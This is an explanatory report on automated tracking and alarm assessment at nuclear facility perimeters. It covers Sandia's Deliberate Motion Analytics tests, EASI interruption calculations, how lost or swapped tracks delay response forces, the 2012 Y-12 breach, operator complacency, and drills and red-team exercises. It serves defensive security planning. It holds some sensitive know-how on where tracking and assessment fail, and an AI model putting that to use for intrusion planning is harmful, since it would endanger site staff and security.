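Simply adding sensors can also cause more false alarms, and frequent false alarms make the staff who monitor them complacent, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Deliberate Motion Analytics* (2024). To address this, Sandia and the company Management Sciences developed Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), software that combines radar, video and other sensors and uses the way a target moves to separate intruders from weather, foliage and moving fences.

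Sandia National Laboratories (2024) reports that radar and video in a traditional two-fence perimeter produced about 5,000 alarms on a rainy day, while the combined system produced no nuisance alarms. In a test in open terrain described by Russell (2021) in *Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA) Beyond the PIDs Fence Line*, DMA detected all 140 simulated intrusions, 35 for each of four ways of moving. With no misses in 35 attempts, the detection rate for each way of moving is at least 92% with 95% confidence.

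Over 28 hours, the radar averaged about 13,000 nuisance alarms a day and the video software about 123,000, although a faulty camera or unstable tower probably inflated the video figure. DMA raised none, but that is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.6 a day, and Russell considered it too early to state a rate. US guidance recommends no more than one nuisance alarm per zone per day.

Later tests simulated the perimeter of a small reactor in 576 trials. *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) estimates the cost at 40% below that of a traditional design, partly because the perimeter needs no lights for detection. This is the developers' own estimate, and the response force might still need lights.

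These tests measured whether DMA detected an intruder. They don't show whether it could keep the same identity number on one person among several, which a handoff requires. Radar could still help by following someone through a gap between two cameras and passing their position to the next camera.

Any software that suppresses alarms could suppress a real one. After Sandia presented its results in July 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked for a vulnerability assessment. *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) describes tests in which several agencies would try to pass the system undetected, and a follow-up to determine whether each failure came from a sensor or the algorithm. Cybersecurity testing would wait until developers had rewritten the software. The 2026 slides gave June 2026 as the assessment's completion date.

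### When to ask an operator

Perimeter security already depends on people to judge alarms. *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026) describes two ways to do this that US guidance accepts. Fixed cameras can show staff at the alarm stations what triggered the alarm and what happened just before it, or guards at fixed posts can look and report. A tracker could use the first method at uncertain handoffs by showing an operator the tracked person and the possible matches side by side.

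The operator's workload depends on how many people the system follows. If it sends one handoff in six for review, following one intruder through six handoffs would produce about one review. Following all staff through 10,000 handoffs a day would produce almost 1,700, or more than one a minute around the clock. An operator could not give each one much attention and would probably start approving matches out of habit.

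The tracked person keeps moving while the operator decides which candidate is the right match. The system can follow every plausible candidate until the operator chooses, then drop the others. This avoids committing to the wrong person too early, but the operator briefly has more than one person to watch.

A system that requests confirmation only at uncertain handoffs would miss the most misleading errors, because it may assign high confidence to every match after an identity swap. It could also request confirmation after two people pass close together and at a random sample of high-confidence handoffs.

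The reference picture matters too, because after a swap the latest stored pictures may show the wrong person, and comparing the new arrival with them could then only confirm the mistake. Showing the picture from the original alarm, or the last one an operator confirmed, would give the operator a chance to notice the swap. Two workers in the same protective clothing may still look identical, so the operator needs a "can't tell" option that makes the system keep both candidates.

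### Testing a whole track

A red-team evaluation asks independent testers to try to defeat the system under controlled conditions. For a tracker, each trial should run from the first alarm until the person stops or the track ends, since a test of single pictures can't show how errors build up. The results should cover:

- the share of handoffs that succeed, and the share of tracks that are still on the right person at the end
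- how long each track stays on the wrong person
- how many losses the system reports, and how long operators take to notice the rest
- the number of false matches and false alarms, including on days without an attack
- which part failed first: the sensor, the detector, association, re-identification or the operator

Each attack needs two comparisons on the same routes, one with ordinary clothes and one with a harmless object of similar size. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, a random patch alone lowered mAP from 90% to 75%. Without that control, the whole drop under attack would have been attributed to the attack.

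Testers should also know how the defences work, because a system that stops only attackers who are unaware of its alarms may give the site false confidence. Detailed findings would help an intruder, so a site should share them only with people who need them.

Measuring an attack's effect reliably takes many trials. ReWorld-Track reports a handoff accuracy of 83.6% on MTMMC. If attacks lowered that to 70%, testers would need about 150 handoffs with the attack and 150 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that the handoffs are independent. Repeated walks by the same few people would provide less information.

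Existing rules offer a starting point, though they cover detection at the boundary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* covers alarms for unauthorized access. According to Horowitz, current guidance recommends 90% detection with 95% confidence, which a sensor can demonstrate by passing 30 out of 30 tests. A tracker with 83.6% handoff accuracy would pass an equivalent test of 30 handoffs only about once in 200 attempts.

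The guidance also allows weekly performance tests at the weakest point of each segment. A sensor that succeeds in at least 50 of 52 weeks needs no additional performance testing, except after repairs or outages. A tracker would also need new tests after each software update, because retraining the re-identification network can change which people it confuses.

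## What does a lost or wrong track do to a response force?

A lost or wrong track can make a response force arrive late, in the wrong place or with too few people. The harm depends on how soon the control room notices the error and how much the response plan relies on the track. A plan that sends responders to positions around the target can still work after a tracking failure that would make it impossible to chase the intruder.

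### From first alarm to interruption

The IAEA's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021) describes how a site detects, delays and responds to an intruder. Detection starts when a sensor goes off or someone reports something suspicious, and ends only when staff have worked out the cause, a step called assessment. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025) therefore multiplies the probability of sensing by the probability of assessment to get the probability of detection. If a sensor reacts to 95% of intruders and staff correctly assess 90% of those alarms, the probability of detection is about 86%.

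Delay comes mostly from barriers such as fences, walls and locked doors. Delay helps the response only when it comes after the first detection. A door that holds an intruder up for two minutes gives responders two more minutes only if they already know about the intruder.

Response means interrupting and then neutralizing the intruder. In the IAEA handbook, interruption requires enough trained and equipped responders to reach the appropriate location in time to stop the intruder's progress. A track can affect how many responders are sent, where they go and how long they take.

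A method called Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, or EASI, turns these functions into one probability. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, presented it at Sandia as a calculation simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. For a single sensor, the version that Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA (2014), sets out is

$$P_I = P(D) \times P(C) \times P(R \mid A)$$

*P*<sub>I</sub> is the probability of interruption. *P*(*D*) is the chance that the intruder sets off an alarm, and *P*(*C*) is the chance that a guard interprets the alarm correctly and gets word to the response force. *P*(*R*|*A*) is the chance that, once alerted, responders arrive before the intruder finishes. With invented values of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the probability of interruption is 0.68. (Assessment belongs to *P*(*C*) here and to detection in the IAEA guidance, so an analyst who mixes the two could count it twice.)

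A second sensor further in adds to the total only for intruders the first one missed. If it has the same *P*(*D*) and *P*(*C*), but a *P*(*R*|*A*) of 0.5 because less time remains, it adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.04.

The IAEA handbook uses a stricter cut-off, counting a sensor only if the response takes less time than the intruder still needs to finish. It calls the last point where this holds the critical detection point. Two sensors that meet this test and each detect 90% of intruders give a probability of interruption of 0.99, and sensors after the critical detection point don't raise it.

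### Where the track comes in

None of these formulas has a term for tracking. A track can't raise the first alarm, because tracking a suspected intruder starts after something has drawn attention to them. Tracking affects the outcome later, through *P*(*R*|*A*), which assumes that responders go to the right place.

According to the IAEA handbook, control room staff should use cameras and any later alarms to keep watching whatever caused an alarm. They should tell the guards and response force about the intruder's path, appearance, weapons and actions. People do the tracking in this procedure, and automated handoff would take over linking the camera views.

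Responders use the track to work out where to go and, together with other tracks, how many intruders there are. It also helps the control room interpret later alarms. Suppose a door alarm sounds two minutes after a fence alarm. If the track leads from the fence to that door, the same person probably set off both alarms. If it leads elsewhere, the commander has to allow for another intruder.

### Four ways for a track to fail

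The consequences below are inferred from how responders would use a track, and no exercise cited here measured them.

When the system reports a track as lost, the control room knows the intruder's last position and how old that information is. For illustration, an intruder walking at 1.5 metres a second across open ground could be anywhere within 30 metres of that position after 20 seconds and within 90 metres after a minute, which is nine times the area. Responders can search that area or fall back on a plan that doesn't need the track. Either choice takes time, and more staff have to take shelter because the intruder could be near any of them. The commander can still make that choice knowing what information is missing.

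A track can also be lost without anyone noticing. The display might keep showing the last position, or the software might end the track while the operator is looking at another screen. The operator then believes the intruder has stopped or is still in the same room. Responders surround an empty place and lose the time it takes to get there, realize it is empty and go somewhere else. Staff along the intruder's actual route get no warning.

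If the track has transferred to another person, the display does not show the error, so the control room sends responders after an employee or a guard. The responders lose more time than they would at an empty room because they have to catch up with a moving person and identify them. This failure is also the most dangerous for staff, since armed responders may approach a colleague whom the control room has described as an intruder, and that colleague may run or reach for a badge. Meanwhile, the system may be following the real intruder under a track number that the control room has dismissed as harmless.

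Some sites could quickly catch an intruder's track that has transferred to a responder. The IAEA handbook mentions systems that show a commander where each responder and vehicle is. If the intruder's track moves in step with a responder's position, it is probably following that responder.

One person can also end up with several tracks. Control room operators then overestimate the number of intruders, and the commander may divide the force or hold people back. Each group is smaller, and the chance of defeating an intruder depends partly on the number of responders. Staff stay locked down for longer while guards look for people who don't exist. The commander can't ignore the extra tracks, because the IAEA evaluation guidance includes attacks by split teams among the scenarios a site may need to consider.

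Track times can narrow the count. Suppose the system shows track 7 for the first 40 seconds, track 12 from 55 to 90 seconds and track 15 from 70 to 110 seconds. Tracks 12 and 15 were in different places at the same moment, so they belong to at least two people unless one is a false detection. Track 7 could be one of those two or a third person. A display that showed "two or three people" would be more accurate than one that showed three. If two intruders shared one track instead, the control room would count too few people.

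### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, except for one benchmark result used to estimate how often a track stays correct. An intruder sets off an alarm and needs another 300 seconds to finish. Responders can either follow the track or go straight to prepared positions that protect the target, which takes 210 seconds regardless of the track.

With a correct track, responders reach the intruder after 180 seconds. The failures change that as follows:

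- The system reports the loss after 60 seconds. The commander redirects everyone to the prepared positions, which takes another 200 seconds.
- Nobody notices the loss. Responders reach an empty place after 180 seconds, spend 30 seconds realizing the mistake and need 150 seconds to get to the target.
- The track transfers to an employee. The timing is the same, except that catching up with a moving person takes another 30 seconds.
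- The track splits in two. Half the force finds the intruder after 180 seconds, but half is too few. The other half checks the second track and arrives after 360 seconds.

Real times vary, so the example uses a normal distribution, as EASI does. The average margin is 300 seconds minus the arrival time, and the standard deviation is 60 seconds.

| Plan and state of the track | Enough responders arrive after | Average margin | Chance of arriving in time |
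|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the track, which is correct | 180 s | 120 s early | 98% |
| Follow the track, reported lost | 260 s | 40 s early | 75% |
| Follow the track, lost unnoticed | 360 s | 60 s late | 16% |
| Follow the track, transferred | 390 s | 90 s late | 7% |
| Follow the track, split in two | 360 s | 60 s late | 16% |
| Go to prepared positions, any track | 210 s | 90 s early | 93% |

Following the track is the better plan if the track is correct. To compare the plans overall, suppose the track has to survive three handoffs and does so 58% of the time, the earlier estimate for pedestrians on a benchmark. Suppose also that the system reports half of the failures and the rest are split equally among the three unreported kinds. Following the track then gives a *P*(*R*|*A*) of 0.75. With the earlier values of 0.9 for *P*(*D*) and 0.95 for *P*(*C*), the probability of interruption is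 0.64, compared with 0.80 for the prepared positions.

Reporting every failure would raise the 0.64 to 0.75 without making the tracker more accurate. Reporting none would lower it to 0.53. With half of the failures reported, the two plans would be equal if the track were correct about 92% of the time, which requires a success rate of about 97% at each of three independent handoffs.

Different numbers could reverse this result. If the prepared positions took 280 seconds to reach, following even an unreliable track would be better. The example also has only one target. At a site with several, a track could help responders choose which positions to take. Waiting at prepared positions also leaves the intruder free for longer, which puts any staff in between at risk. A commander could combine the plans by sending most people to the prepared positions and using the track to warn staff and guide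 a smaller team.

A single figure such as 0.64 also doesn't show how uncertain the inputs are. JAEA extended EASI by sampling a value for each uncertain term in 5,000 trials on a hypothetical facility, which gave a range of probabilities of interruption. The same approach would suit tracking, because handoff accuracy varies widely with the length of the gap and the number of look-alikes.

### Fresh detections at zone boundaries

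A sensor on an inner door or fence can correct a wrong track because it shows where somebody is now, even if earlier handoffs failed. In EASI, that sensor adds little once the first sensor has detected the intruder. But if responders depend on a track, the inner sensor is useful whether or not the first one worked.

Suppose the intruder in the example reaches an inner door after 120 seconds. The door sensor has a 90% chance of detecting them, and the control room has a 95% chance of interpreting and passing on the alarm. Responders then need 160 seconds to reach the target, so on average they arrive after 280 seconds, which is 20 seconds early.

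| Unreported failure | Chance of arriving in time without the door sensor | With the door sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Lost unnoticed | 16% | 56% |
| Transferred | 7% | 55% |
| Split in two | 16% | 56% |

The overall probability of interruption for the plan that follows the track rises from 0.64 to 0.72, still below the 0.80 for the prepared positions. The result depends heavily on when the new alarm comes. If it came after 200 seconds, responders would arrive after 360 seconds, no sooner than if they had found the room empty themselves.

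These figures depend on the control room believing the door alarm. With a transferred track, the screen shows the supposed intruder somewhere else, so an operator might dismiss the alarm as a fault or treat it as a second person. A site could make it a rule to trust an assessed alarm over the track when they disagree. The commander would then protect the target before working out how many intruders there are.

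A working boundary sensor that stays silent also helps, because it suggests that the intruder hasn't crossed.

### Missed on screen at Y-12

A site can have working alarms and still fail to assess them. This happened at the Y-12 National Security Complex, a US nuclear weapons site that processes and stores uranium. On 28 July 2012, three trespassers cut through its fences and defaced the outside of a building for highly enriched uranium. The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes several failures in the response. It doesn't mention automated tracking, so the case is evidence about people and equipment in general.

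A fixed camera that covered the area had been out of service for about six months. The site had classed cameras as "security significant" instead of "critical", which allowed repairs to wait. Officers also told investigators that nobody briefed them on equipment outages at the start of a shift. They often learned of an outage only when they tried to use the equipment to assess an alarm.

One officer checked the area with a movable camera, although the rules required a fixed one. The trespassers were visible on the movable camera, but the officer didn't notice them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside. When the trespassers hammered on the wall, officers assumed they were maintenance workers. The officers said such workers often arrived unannounced at night, though site officials described an established process for approving the work.

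Several alarms had gone off, but supervisors did not send an officer promptly. The first officer to arrive noticed the trespassers only when they walked up to the patrol vehicle and surrendered. The dispatchers had used mobile phones instead of a shared radio channel, which would have let everyone hear the same information and kept a recording.

In the formula, *P*(*D*) was high and *P*(*C*) was low. A federal assessment two months earlier had found a high probability of detecting intruders, but the Inspector General said it had covered only the alarm system. A senior official also suggested that false alarms and heavy use of stopgap measures may have made the guards complacent.

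The missed picture and the mistake about maintenance workers are the most relevant details for automated tracking. A correct track may achieve little if the operator doesn't look at the picture. People can also mistake an intruder for someone harmless without any help from software, and a track that labels the intruder as an employee would make that mistake easier to make.

### How operators follow people between cameras

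Operators already find it hard to follow someone manually. In *Looking for trouble*, Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2013) recorded the eye movements of two police camera operators in Dundee during real shifts. Their control room received about 100 camera feeds and had a wall of 47 monitors, but both operators spent more than 90% of their time looking at the one monitor where they could call up any view. To follow a suspect this way, they have to know which cameras are next to each other on the ground, because those views may be far apart on the wall.

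Two operators, each recorded for three 15-minute sessions, can't represent all control rooms, and one stayed on each view about 35 seconds longer than the other. But the preference for one screen matters for automated tracking, because if the software chooses the view on that screen, a wrong handoff also takes the real intruder out of the operator's sight.

Adding screens can reduce the share of events that operators notice. Stainer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people watching prison cameras detected 83% of suspicious events with four monitors and 84% with nine, but only 64% with 16. The IAEA handbook notes that a large nuclear site may have several hundred cameras and sensors, and recommends designing the console so that it doesn't overload staff with information.

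Operators who know their own camera system well may be better able to find a person they have lost. A camera trainer argues in *CCTV surveillance tracking and camera layout displays* (2016) that a major reason for failed tracking has always been that operators don't know their systems well enough. The claim is based on professional experience, and the article's opening offers no measurements. It still suggests a risk in automating handoff, because operators who rarely follow anyone by hand could lose the skill they need when the software fails.

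Software can also help operators search for a lost person, but the search is usually slow. According to *Operator-in-the-Loop Deep Sequential Multi-camera Feature Fusion for Person Re-identification* (2018), operators may have to scan a long ranked list for every camera, and the software usually produces each list without using the sightings they have already confirmed. The paper's method uses each confirmed sighting to improve the ranking for the next camera. If an operator confirms the wrong person, though, the method could steer later searches towards that person.

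### Trusting the track too much

People who supervise automation often check it too rarely, which researchers call complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* lists the results as failing to act, acting on misleading information and acting late. Both experts and beginners make these errors, which are more likely when the system is highly reliable. A more reliable tracker could therefore leave operators less prepared for its remaining mistakes.

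*Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes reliance as leaving a system alone when it gives no alert. A control room relying on its software in this way would miss an unreported loss, because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to intervene. With a transferred track, the operator instead acts on the software's output and sends people to the location it shows.

Operators can also reject correct advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* calls this "disuse" and uses "misuse" for accepting wrong advice. After several wrong tracks, a commander might ignore a correct one that would have brought responders to the intruder in time.

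According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, automated help that is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time may be worse than no help, yet people often keep relying on it to save effort. A tracker can succeed at 84% of handoffs, which is above that range, and still keep a track through three handoffs only 58% of the time, which is below it. The 70% to 75% range comes from other kinds of task, so it can't be a pass mark for tracking, but it shows why a site should evaluate the whole track that responders act on as well as the single handoff.

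### What the screen should show

Adding a confidence score as a warning may not be enough. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a simulated mission. An automated adviser recommended one and was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

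Showing the adviser's confidence did not improve the students' accuracy overall. When the adviser was less confident, they rejected more of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the correct advice and took longer to decide. Explaining how the adviser had reached its recommendation improved accuracy and made decisions faster. The experiment tested students at a desk, so the effect on guards during an alarm could differ.

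A tracker's explanation could show the operator the evidence behind the last handoff. This would include the side-by-side pictures described earlier, the travel time between the two cameras, and any other person who matched nearly as well.

Time since the last sighting is simpler and harder to misread. The display should distinguish a position that a camera shows now from one that the software only predicts, and the predicted area should grow as time passes. Showing when a person or an independent sensor last confirmed the identity also helps, because a track that has transferred to the wrong person would still look up to date if only the sighting time were shown. A commander who reads "Seen 2 seconds ago, identity last confirmed 95 seconds ago" can see that the position is current but the identity check is old.

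The same screen should mark cameras and sensors that are out of service. At Y-12, officers learned of such outages during an alarm.

### Declaring a track lost

A declared lost-track drill would turn an unnoticed or half-noticed failure into a known one. In the worked example, this difference was worth more than two minutes for a transferred track. The drill could run as follows:

1. The operator announces on the shared radio channel that the track is lost, with the last confirmed place, time and description.
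2. The commander stops directing people by the track and switches to the plan that protects the target.
3. Staff in every area that the intruder could have reached receive the same instruction to shelter or stay where they are.
4. One operator searches the neighbouring views, while another keeps watching for new alarms.
5. The track returns to use only after a person has compared it with the picture from the original alarm and announced the result.

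A time limit should trigger the first step, so that step doesn't depend on an operator's willingness to admit a loss. In the example, a report after 60 seconds left a 75% chance of arriving in time. If the commander heard after 30 seconds and the remaining journey still took 200 seconds, the chance would be 88%. But a limit that is too short would make the commander abandon good tracks during ordinary gaps between cameras. Each site would have to set the limit from its own tests.

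The drill should also cover a track that someone merely doubts. An operator who sees that the tracked person is wearing a guard's uniform should be able to declare the identity uncertain without first proving the software wrong. Responders need to hear this immediately, since it affects how they approach the person. Because a track alone is weak evidence of identity, a site could also protect staff by requiring responders to confirm by sight who someone is and what they are doing before treating them as the intruder.

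### Exercises that include wrong tracks

According to the IAEA handbook, training exercises should normally test the tracking of intruders. The IAEA evaluation guidance also suggests tests in which false data reach the central alarm station after an undetected cyberattack. Such a test could easily include a wrong track, whether an attack or an ordinary mistake caused it.

Sites can start with a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through a scenario. The organizers reveal a track one step at a time, then disclose that it switched to an employee at the second handoff. The exercise costs little and shows whether the written procedures give anyone authority to overrule the software.

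Control room tests with recorded or simulated video can then measure what operators do under time pressure. Organizers could create each of the four failures without warning and record how long someone takes to question the track, what the operator tells the responders and how many people the commander sends to the wrong place. These tests need no armed responders, so a site can repeat them often enough to compare displays and time limits.

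Full force-on-force exercises, in which responders face a mock adversary, would show whether a redirected force still arrives in time. They are expensive, and a site can run only a few. They also carry a risk, because a deliberately wrong track sends responders towards someone who isn't the mock adversary. That person should be a briefed participant, not an unsuspecting employee. The IAEA handbook calls for measures to protect participants if a real alarm occurs during the exercise, and for a separate force on standby where the site requires one.

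Most exercises should still contain a correct track. If the software were wrong every time, staff would learn to ignore it, and the exercises would not test whether they can tell a correct track from a wrong one.
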